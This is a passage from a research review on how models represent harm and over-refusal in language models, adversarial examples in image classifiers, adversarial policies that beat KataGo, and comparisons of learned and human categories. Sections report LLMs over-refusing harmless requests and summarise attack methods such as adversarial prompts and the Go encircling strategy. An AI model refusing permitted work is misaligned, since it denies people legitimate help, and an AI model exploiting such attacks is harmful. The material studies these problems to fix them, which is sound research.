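Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score the model's "belief", but it's less general than that word suggests. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the detectors based on Llama3 and Qwen2 caught only 31.7% and 34.0% of the unsafe messages. The Llama2 detector caught 72.7% but also misclassified almost two thirds of the safe ones. On another dataset, adding about 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful set raised the Qwen2 detector's detection rate for that category from 21.5% to 94.1%.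 That comparison covers only unsafe messages, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The researchers present their work as proof that separate directions exist in models of this size, and they leave open whether larger models have them.

Chua and colleagues found that a model can also register harmful content while writing it, even when its representation of the prompt had not marked the request as harmful. They designed a training method that raises both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful requests. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of the representations with the two directions, the loss for a harmful request is

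max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target value. With a target of 0.5, a request with cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless request, any positive cosine adds to the loss. The method applies the same rule to the early part of the model's response.

Chua and colleagues report that adversarial prompts obtained harmful answers less than a quarter as often after this training, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and that over-refusal fell below its original level. The loss has a separate term for each of the two directions and no term that makes one depend on the other, although they describe the method as coupling them. The training also teaches refusals directly. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the original models lacked a link between recognition and refusal.

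### Over-refused requests that lie among harmful ones

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about harmless requests that models refuse. They trained probes at every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 malicious requests and 100 ordinary ones. The probes separated these two groups well, but they also classified most of a set of 100 over-refused requests as malicious. The researchers concluded that the models can't effectively distinguish over-refused requests from malicious ones.

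Researchers converted the representations at each layer into the words the model would most likely produce from them. Ordinary requests gave words like "sure" and "glad", and malicious ones gave words like "sorry". Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses gave a mixture, which suggests that they lie near the boundary rather than deep in the refusal region.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Zhang and colleagues read the representations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues also found refused harmless requests among the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to refusal. Zhang and colleagues' probes may have learned to detect a coming refusal, since their training data included no harmless requests that the models refused.

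The probes may also have missed a difference between malicious and over-refused requests. They were trained to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, which differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. A probe trained to separate malicious requests from over-refused ones might have done much better. The groups also overlap in Zhang and colleagues' two-dimensional plot, but those two dimensions account for only 47% of the variation in the final layer of Llama3, so the groups could still be separate in the other dimensions.

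### Shifting a threshold and separating the classes

Suppose a model receives 1,900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and refuses 5% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones. It refuses 95 of each. Half of its refusals are wrong, even though it handles 95% of each group correctly, because harmless requests are 19 times as common.

These rates would occur if the model gave each request a harm score and refused those above a threshold of 1.645, and if the scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3.29 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The table shows the effects of moving the threshold and of moving the means further apart.

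| Distance between means | Threshold | Wrong refusals out of 1,900 | Right refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 1.3 | 184 | 98 |
| 3.29 | 1.645 | 95 | 95 |
| 3.29 | 2.3 | 20 | 84 |
| 4 | 2 | 43 | 98 |

Raising the threshold prevents most of the wrong refusals but lets more harmful requests through, and lowering it does the reverse. When the means are 4 apart, a threshold of 2 gives fewer errors of both kinds than the original model.

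If the bell-curve assumption holds, the calculation also works backwards, so the two refusal rates are enough to estimate the distance between the means, here called the separation. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for making models safer, and their averages for Llama3-8B-Instruct show why both error rates matter. "Harmful answers" is the share of adversarial prompts that got a harmful answer. The last column is calculated from the other two and is only a rough guide, because the averages combine several test sets.

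| Version of Llama3 | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Estimated separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.71% | 40.31% | 1.3 |
| DPO | 5.21% | 55.86% | 1.5 |
| RB | 5.46% | 75.96% | 0.9 |
| NPO | 2.62% | 89.82% | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.61% | 25.36% | 2.0 |

The three existing methods all reduced harmful answers, but mainly by making the model refuse more. NPO had the fewest harmful answers and the lowest estimated separation. The new method gives less weight during training to harmful examples that resemble over-refused requests, and trains the model to refuse partway through a response. In Llama3, it reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals.

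The results for the other two models were weaker. In Mistral-7B, harmful answers fell from 46.06% to 12.17%, while over-refusal rose from 13.51% to 21.04%. The estimated separation still increased, from 1.2 to 2.0, so the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests better and also became more cautious. In Qwen2.5-7B, both rates changed by about one percentage point or less.

### Training on pairs that differ in the behaviour requested

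One way to improve separation is to show the model harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tried this with political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). They wanted a model to refuse requests for propaganda or manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. In one of their pairs, the harmless request is a question about the role the Australian Border Force played in the country's refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one is an instruction to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious.

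Training on refusals alone caused severe over-refusal. In one version of the experiment, it raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-8B on harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. The separation estimate for the general tests and XSTest fell slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.3, which suggests that the training mostly lowered the model's threshold for refusing. The estimate is rough because the tests use different prompts and different automated judges.

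The researchers then added 4,986 harmless counterparts of harmful prompts to the training data. For these prompts, the loss penalised departures from the original model's outputs, so that the model would keep answering them. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The model refused 4.16% of the harmless prompts, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of the harmful ones, down from 91.88%. This amounts to about 443 fewer refusals of harmless prompts and 64 fewer refusals of harmful ones.

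Refusals of harmless and harmful requests both fell, but most of the improvement came from telling the two kinds of request apart better. Moving the threshold alone would also have lowered both rates. However, the original rates imply a separation of 1.84, and at that separation, cutting refusals of harmless requests to 4.16% would have reduced refusals of harmful requests to about 54%. They fell only to 87.72%, which implies that the separation rose to about 2.9.

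The researchers repeated the experiment with longer training, general harmless requests in both training sets, and a version of the paired data with refusals removed. They also tested a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Harmless refused, without pairs | Harmless refused, with pairs | Harmful refused, without pairs | Harmful refused, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 4.6% | 90.6% | 87.8% |
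| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% | 28.7% | 85.3% | 81.0% |

Without the paired data, the DeepSeek model refused harmless and harmful prompts almost equally often, so it had learned to refuse prompts for their subject rather than for the behaviour they asked for. Adding the paired data corrected much of this, but the model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts.

The effect extended to unfamiliar topics only in a limited sense. The test pairs covered different subtopics from the training data, but they were all still about politics and were generated by the same method. López-Ávila and colleagues had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the two sets. They had also built a dataset about religion but had not yet tested any model on it.

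The paired data barely changed over-refusal on XSTest, which stayed at 13.2% in Qwen3-8B and rose from 18.0% to 19.2% in the DeepSeek model. The pairs corrected the boundary around political persuasion without changing how the models handled alarming words elsewhere. A separate set of 11,955 harmless prompts with such words, for example about "liquidating" assets, reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this also led to more harmful answers.

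Most of these results come from single training runs. Where the researchers compared two random seeds, over-refusal on the harmless halves differed by at most 6.5 percentage points, far less than the effect of the paired data. A more serious weakness is that one automated judge, WildGuard, both filtered the training responses and scored the refusals in the final test, so any consistent mistake it made could have entered the model's training and then counted as a success.

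Retraining the model also can't correct refusals that come from another part of the system. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the over-refusals users would see came from the classifier, and probing the model's representations would not show where the classifier's boundary lies.

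### Where the line should lie

As with the robot's crossing, the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. In the example with 1,900 harmless and 100 harmful requests, if answering a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold is about 2.54, which gives 11 wrong refusals and 77 correct ones. If answering a harmful request is 19 times as bad, the best threshold is the original 1.645, which gives 95 wrong refusals and 95 correct ones.

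The weight given to each type of error can change which training method looks best. Zhang and colleagues rank methods by a weighted average of the two error rates, where lower is better. With equal weights, their own method scores 17.0 on Llama3 and DPO scores 30.5. With 95% of the weight on harmful answers, DPO does better, scoring 7.7 against 9.4, and at 90% the two are practically tied. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting 70% to 90% of the weight on harmful answers in settings such as healthcare and the courts, and 30% to 50% for coding and creative tools.

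People also disagree about which requests are harmful. López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between manipulation and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". One of their harmful prompts asks for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded. A company might not want its customer service assistant to write that, but a debating coach or a columnist could reasonably ask for it. The 87.72% rate of "right" refusals therefore measures how well the model followed the researchers' policy, and some of those refusals would count as mistakes under a different policy.

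## Searches for small changes that alter the decision

An ordinary image classifier has a decision boundary very close to almost every image, yet random noise rarely pushes an image across it. A deliberate search succeeds because it changes every pixel in the direction that best moves the image toward the boundary.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the rest, all by the full 8/255, each change adds about 0.00063 to the score, and together they add 1.93. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each number at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √3,072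 × 0.00063, or about 0.035. The aligned changes have about 55 times the effect, although each number changes by the same amount in both cases.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, when other researchers suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples. If n inputs have weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n. The paper also introduced the quick pixel-shifting search described earlier. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the search raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on deeper networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to those networks being close to linear. The changes to the digits were large, at a quarter of the brightness range,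 but people could still read the digits.

Whether a shift in the score changes the decision depends on how far the score is from the boundary. If the average images of two classes differ by 0.2 in every number, in the direction of the weights, their scores differ by 12.3, and a shift of 1.93 won't take a typical image to the boundary halfway between them. If they differ by only 0.01, their scores differ by 0.61, and a typical image reaches the boundary with a change of 0.005 per number, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. The classifier can still be very accurate in the second case. If each number varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's standard deviation is 0.11, and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

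### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that real images contain many faint but predictive signals like the one in the second case. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely on non-robust features whenever they help.

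To test this, they took training images from CIFAR-10 and picked a new class at random for each. They searched for a small change that made an ordinary network assign the image to the new class, then relabelled the image to match. Most of the new labels would have looked wrong to a person, since a photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

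The small changes may also have slightly altered some visible features, which could account for a little of that accuracy. A second version of the experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause. It assigned the same wrong label to every image in a class, so a network that learned from visible content would have done worse than chance on the test. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the changes must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

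In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how real these patterns are. They built one dataset with only robust features and another with only fragile ones, then trained networks on each using four methods. Three of the methods used no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how much each network had learned by adding a simple classifier on top. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary images, whatever the method. With fragile features, that figure fell as low as 31%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

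This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. Li and colleagues extracted the fragile features from networks trained with labels. Networks trained in other ways may rely on different ones, but a classifier trained with labels is still vulnerable through the fragile features it uses. The evidence about robust features is weaker than it first seemed. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a robust classifier, but Li and colleagues found that such classifiers had only limited robustness against stronger attacks.

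### Features that share directions

A third explanation concerns how networks store features. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features overlap and interfere. The simplest case has three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

- feature 1 points along (1, 0)
- feature 2 points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 points along (−0.5, −0.87)

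The network computes a feature's strength as the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its computed strength is 1. Activating feature 2 lowers this to 0.5, and then activating feature 3 as well lowers it to 0. The three directions add up to (0, 0), so the representation is now the same as if no feature were active.

This arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. If each is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, features 2 and 3 cancel feature 1 in only one in 400 of the inputs that contain it. But an attacker can produce this combination on purpose. In a large layer, a feature may overlap slightly with hundreds of others. If it has a dot product of −0.1 with each of 100 features, activating them all at a strength of 0.1 lowers its reading by 1. These small effects add up in the same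 way as the small pixel changes in the linear classifier.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that reconstructed 100 features from 20 hidden units. The rarer they made each feature, the more features the network stored and the more vulnerable it became to adversarial attack. In one version of the attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms. The arrangement of the features also matters, since vulnerability dropped when they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

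Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features that the toy networks stored, which suggests that superposition and robustness affect each other. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The descriptions were more accurate for classifiers with stronger adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would make their representations easier to describe however much their features overlap.

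Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task in which they could recalculate the correct answer after any change to an input. Each input contained some evidence for every class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. When the network's middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When the layer had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and robustness fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension rose.

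They also derived a formula for the best attack from the feature directions, and the changes that their search found matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability, because it gives the best attack on any linear network of this design, with or without superposition. The comparison with the uncompressed network is much better evidence that superposition is the source.

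Superposition might also explain why an adversarial example built for one network often works on another. Networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data made every network arrange its features the same way, 98% of attacks transferred.

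Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of image classifiers and checked whether attacks changed the scores of uninvolved classes as the overlap between class directions predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Some of this difference follows from the design, because with two dimensions all ten scores depend on the same two numbers and have to move together. Accuracy on unaltered images was also lower with two dimensions, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% with ten.

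Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training often increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should always reduce it. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly activity spreads over them. Four equally active features count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the count to as much as twice its original level. On tasks with ten classes, it lowered the count by up to 60%, although wide networks could still gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold.

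Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features and those without it drop some. That could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to learn ImageNet, a much harder task. However, both measurements depend on how well the autoencoder works, and Bereska and colleagues advise using theirs only to compare networks.

### How the explanations fit together

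The three explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. Linearity explains how small changes add up, fragile features are patterns in the data that such changes can imitate, and superposition is a way of storing features that lets them interfere with one another. Ilyas and colleagues say that their results don't rule out other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

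Explanations of adversarial examples differ on whether a network with a separate dimension for every feature would be vulnerable. If fragile features are enough to cause adversarial examples, it still would be. Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed network was not vulnerable, but their artificial data contained no fragile features, so this result can't settle the question.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to share the space. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

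The result is clear-cut partly because of the numbers he chose. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the length of the whole input. At the highest sparsity, the attack was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the network had little chance of preserving those features. The difference between robust and fragile features is probably less extreme in real images.

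### What defences guarantee and what they cost

Adversarial training aims to minimize the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within a set limit, instead of the ordinary average loss. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

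This kind of training offers no formal guarantee, because a stronger search may find changes that the training search missed. Researchers therefore test defences with collections of strong attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does this for CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 to each number in an image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attacks. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026.

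| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Network with provable robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The best entry is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended network, but its developers used a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. Attacks within the limit can still change its answer on about 20% of test images that it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 42.66%.

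These scores are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. One network on the CIFAR-10 list scored 71.28% under the standard set of attacks, but 64.20% once testers added adversarial examples built for a related network.

Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the decision, instead of searching for one that does. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the frequency of the most common label can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common label has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than σz can alter the result, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion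 p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, z is 1.28 and the guaranteed distance is 0.32. The classifier has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set.

Larger guarantees require more noise, and noise hides details the classifier uses. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers has a length of 1.74. To cover it with p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to full brightness.

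The provably robust network in the table uses a different method, which calculates limits on how far the scores can move. The proof covers 32.24% of test images, and attacks leave 32.64% correct, so the network's true robust accuracy must lie between the two. The best entry's 73.71% has no such proven lower limit. However, the provable network loses much of its ordinary accuracy and misclassifies more than half of unaltered images. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the set distance, so the answer may be wrong to begin with, or the change may be one that should have altered it.

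### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. Unlike an image classifier, it pursues a goal over hundreds of moves, and an opponent can alter its input only by playing legal moves.

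*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained for the single purpose of beating KataGo.

The adversary plays poorly by ordinary standards, but it leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The ring falls on the wrong side of KataGo's decision boundary between groups that need defending and groups that don't.

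The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, probably because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on finely calculated moves or on one program's exact weights.

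KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were again versions of the encircling strategy. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

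Tseng and colleagues chose Go because its rules are narrow and its programs are already far stronger than people, which should make it a favourable case for robustness. Their results give reason to worry about agents in less orderly settings, but they don't show that every such agent has a comparable weakness or that no defence could work.

### How often the failures occur

A successful search proves that a failure exists but does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. In the linear classifier with faint signals, a typical image's score is 0.31 from the boundary. Aligned changes of 8/255 shift the score by six times that distance, so an attack on a typical image always succeeds. If the changes have random signs instead, the chance of a large enough shift is below one in 10^16. Goodfellow and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as unlikely to occur naturally.

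Inputs that exploit a weakness can become more common once people know about it. Ordinary opponents had little reason to steer KataGo into encircling positions, but anyone who has learned the strategy can now do so in every game. The risk therefore depends on who supplies the inputs and what they stand to gain, which a search for adversarial examples doesn't measure.

Estimating a system's failure rate on ordinary inputs requires a random sample of them. If the system makes no mistakes on a sample of 3,000, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. That estimate no longer holds if an opponent chooses the inputs or the system moves to a setting with different inputs.

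## Comparisons of learned categories with human ones

A model's label for an adversarial example counts as a mistake only because people would still give the altered input its original label. Researchers also compare learned and human categories more directly, by giving people and models the same items and checking whether both group the items the same way.

### How the comparison works

The simplest method is to have people and a model label the same items and count the matches. But a person and a model can both label a lizard correctly and still differ on whether it is more like a dog or a fern. Many studies therefore ask people to rate the similarity of pairs, to arrange pictures so that similar ones lie close together, or to pick the odd one out of three. Researchers then calculate the similarity of two items from the model's representations of them, for example as a dot product or cosine.

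The table shows invented similarity scores for four items.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| lizard and fish | 7 | 5 |
| dog and lizard | 6 | 3 |
| dog and fish | 5 | 2 |
| lizard and fern | 3 | 6 |
| fish and fern | 2 | 4 |
| dog and fern | 1 | 1 |

The two scales need not match, so researchers usually use a rank correlation to compare the order of the pairs. Here the correlation is 0.37. Given a dog, a lizard and a fern, people would pick the fern as the odd one out. The model would pick the dog, because it scores the lizard and the fern as the most similar pair.

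The result can depend on which layer researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the last layer matched people best in every convolutional network tested, while the middle layers did in vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) trained on captioned pictures. A low score may therefore mean that researchers looked at the wrong layer. A high correlation doesn't show where a decision boundary lies, since two systems can rank all pairs in the same order of similarity and still draw the line between "similar" and "different" in different places.

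### Objects at three levels of abstraction

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that the image classifier ViT-B represented lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of image triplet, then measured how often models picked the same image as most people. Random guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the time.

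| Images in the triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On two sides of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Classifiers like ViT-B did about as well as people at category boundaries, partly because they were trained on labels that people had chosen. The networks learned from these labels which images belong together, but not that a lizard is closer to a dog than to a fern. ViT-B scored 36% on broadly different categories, barely better than guessing.

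Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the representations of one large image network so that it predicted human odd-one-out choices on photographs of 1,854 objects. It matched 61.7% of choices on a test set, close to the limit of about 66.7% set by disagreement between people. They then used this network as a teacher to retrain other networks. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations, drew two images from one cluster and a third from another, and trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for which image was the odd one out.

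After retraining, the models agreed with the majority on broadly different categories more often than people did. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) explain in the study's preprint that the human figure compares each person with the majority of the others. If 62% of people pick the same image in each triplet, the average person agrees with the majority 62% of the time, but a model that always picks the most popular image agrees 100% of the time. A model can therefore exceed the human figure by choosing the majority answer more often than a typical person does.

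The retrained models also became less certain on triplets that people took longer to answer. For broadly different categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image networks had done before retraining, and clearly worse than the retrained ones. Newer multimodal models might do better.

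### Word categories and typicality

People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for typicality in more than 40 language models, using ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s.

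They sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the two matched, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance, with a typical score of about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that was not designed to write text, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

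Shani and colleagues also tested whether models capture typicality. They measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human typicality ratings. For most models that generate text, the correlation at the input layer was below 0.15, compared with 0.38 for BERT. The correlation was even lower at the layers with the best clusters. But a model might encode typicality in some other way, so it could fail this test and still answer correctly when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The method also requires access to a model's representations, so the researchers couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

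Their most striking claim is that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. They give each grouping a score, where lower is better:

score = bits needed to specify an item's group + average squared distance of items from their group's mean

Suppose a model's representations place four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6. If the animals are split into two pairs, it takes 1 bit to record which pair an animal belongs to. The score adds this bit to the average squared distance between each animal and its pair's mean. Dividing them into birds and mammals puts every animal 2.5 from its pair's mean, for a score of 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Pairing the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal puts every animal 0.5 from its pair's mean, for a score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

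Clusters from the models' representations always scored better than the human categories. However, the researchers made these clusters with k-means, which searches for groups with the smallest average squared distance from their means, and that distance is the second part of the score. Categories that people developed for other reasons would almost always score worse, so the result is weak evidence that language models have a different strategy. The evidence on typicality doesn't have this problem.

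### Shape and texture

Another way to compare categories is to test images in which two cues conflict and see which cue determines the label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style-transfer software to give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified the result as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, whereas people mostly classify such images by shape. They then retrained the same network design on a version of ImageNet with repainted textures, and it came to rely on shape.

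The usual score is

shape bias = decisions that match the shape / decisions that match either the shape or the texture

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50 typically follows the texture in 70–80% of these decisions, so its shape bias is 20–30%. The score ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. A network that labels 200 of 1,000 images by shape and 600 by texture has a shape bias of 25%, as does one that labels 20 by shape, 60 by texture and 920 by neither.

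Recent work questions whether the test isolates texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline, and that the test's design may have steered people towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the outline of the "texture" object is still visible. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted images did, even though this change to the images could not have altered how the networks represent shape.

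These problems make it hard to rank current models by shape bias. The 70–80% figure describes a network design from 2015, and training can change it a lot. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, reports that training modelled on human visual development made models rely more on shape, but it measures this with the same shape-bias score.

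### Model metamers

Model metamers can reveal differences between learned and human categories that nobody has thought of, whereas cue-conflict tests examine a difference that researchers already suspect. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce nearly the same representation at some layer of a network. In the near/far network, the inputs −2 and 2 have different hidden representations, (0, 2) and (2, 0), but both add up to 2, so the inputs are metamers at the sum but not at the hidden layer. Once two inputs have the same representation at one layer, later layers compute the same values for both, so the network must give them the same label.

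In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by recording a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen layer. With the network's weights fixed, they then adjusted an image of random noise step by step until its activations closely matched the recorded ones. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original image's far more closely than those of two random natural images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

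Metamers from the early layers still looked much like the original image, and people could usually recognise them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers of all ten standard image networks, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word from a list of 793.

Neither labelled training nor texture bias explains why the metamers were unrecognisable. Networks trained without labels produced equally unrecognisable metamers, and networks trained on images repainted to change their textures did no better than ordinary ones. Adding random noise during training didn't help either, but adversarial perturbations of the same size made the metamers considerably more recognisable. Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less often than natural images.

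Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late metamers either, and those they could recognise tended to be the ones people could. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary between networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since images that matched the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

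A metamer's appearance also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search on standard networks and found images that differed more from the original, yet other networks could classify them far better than metamers from late layers. The inputs a network treats alike therefore include both recognisable images and noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample these inputs evenly, so their results show that a network's "dog" region contains images that no person would call a dog, but not what share of the region those images make up.

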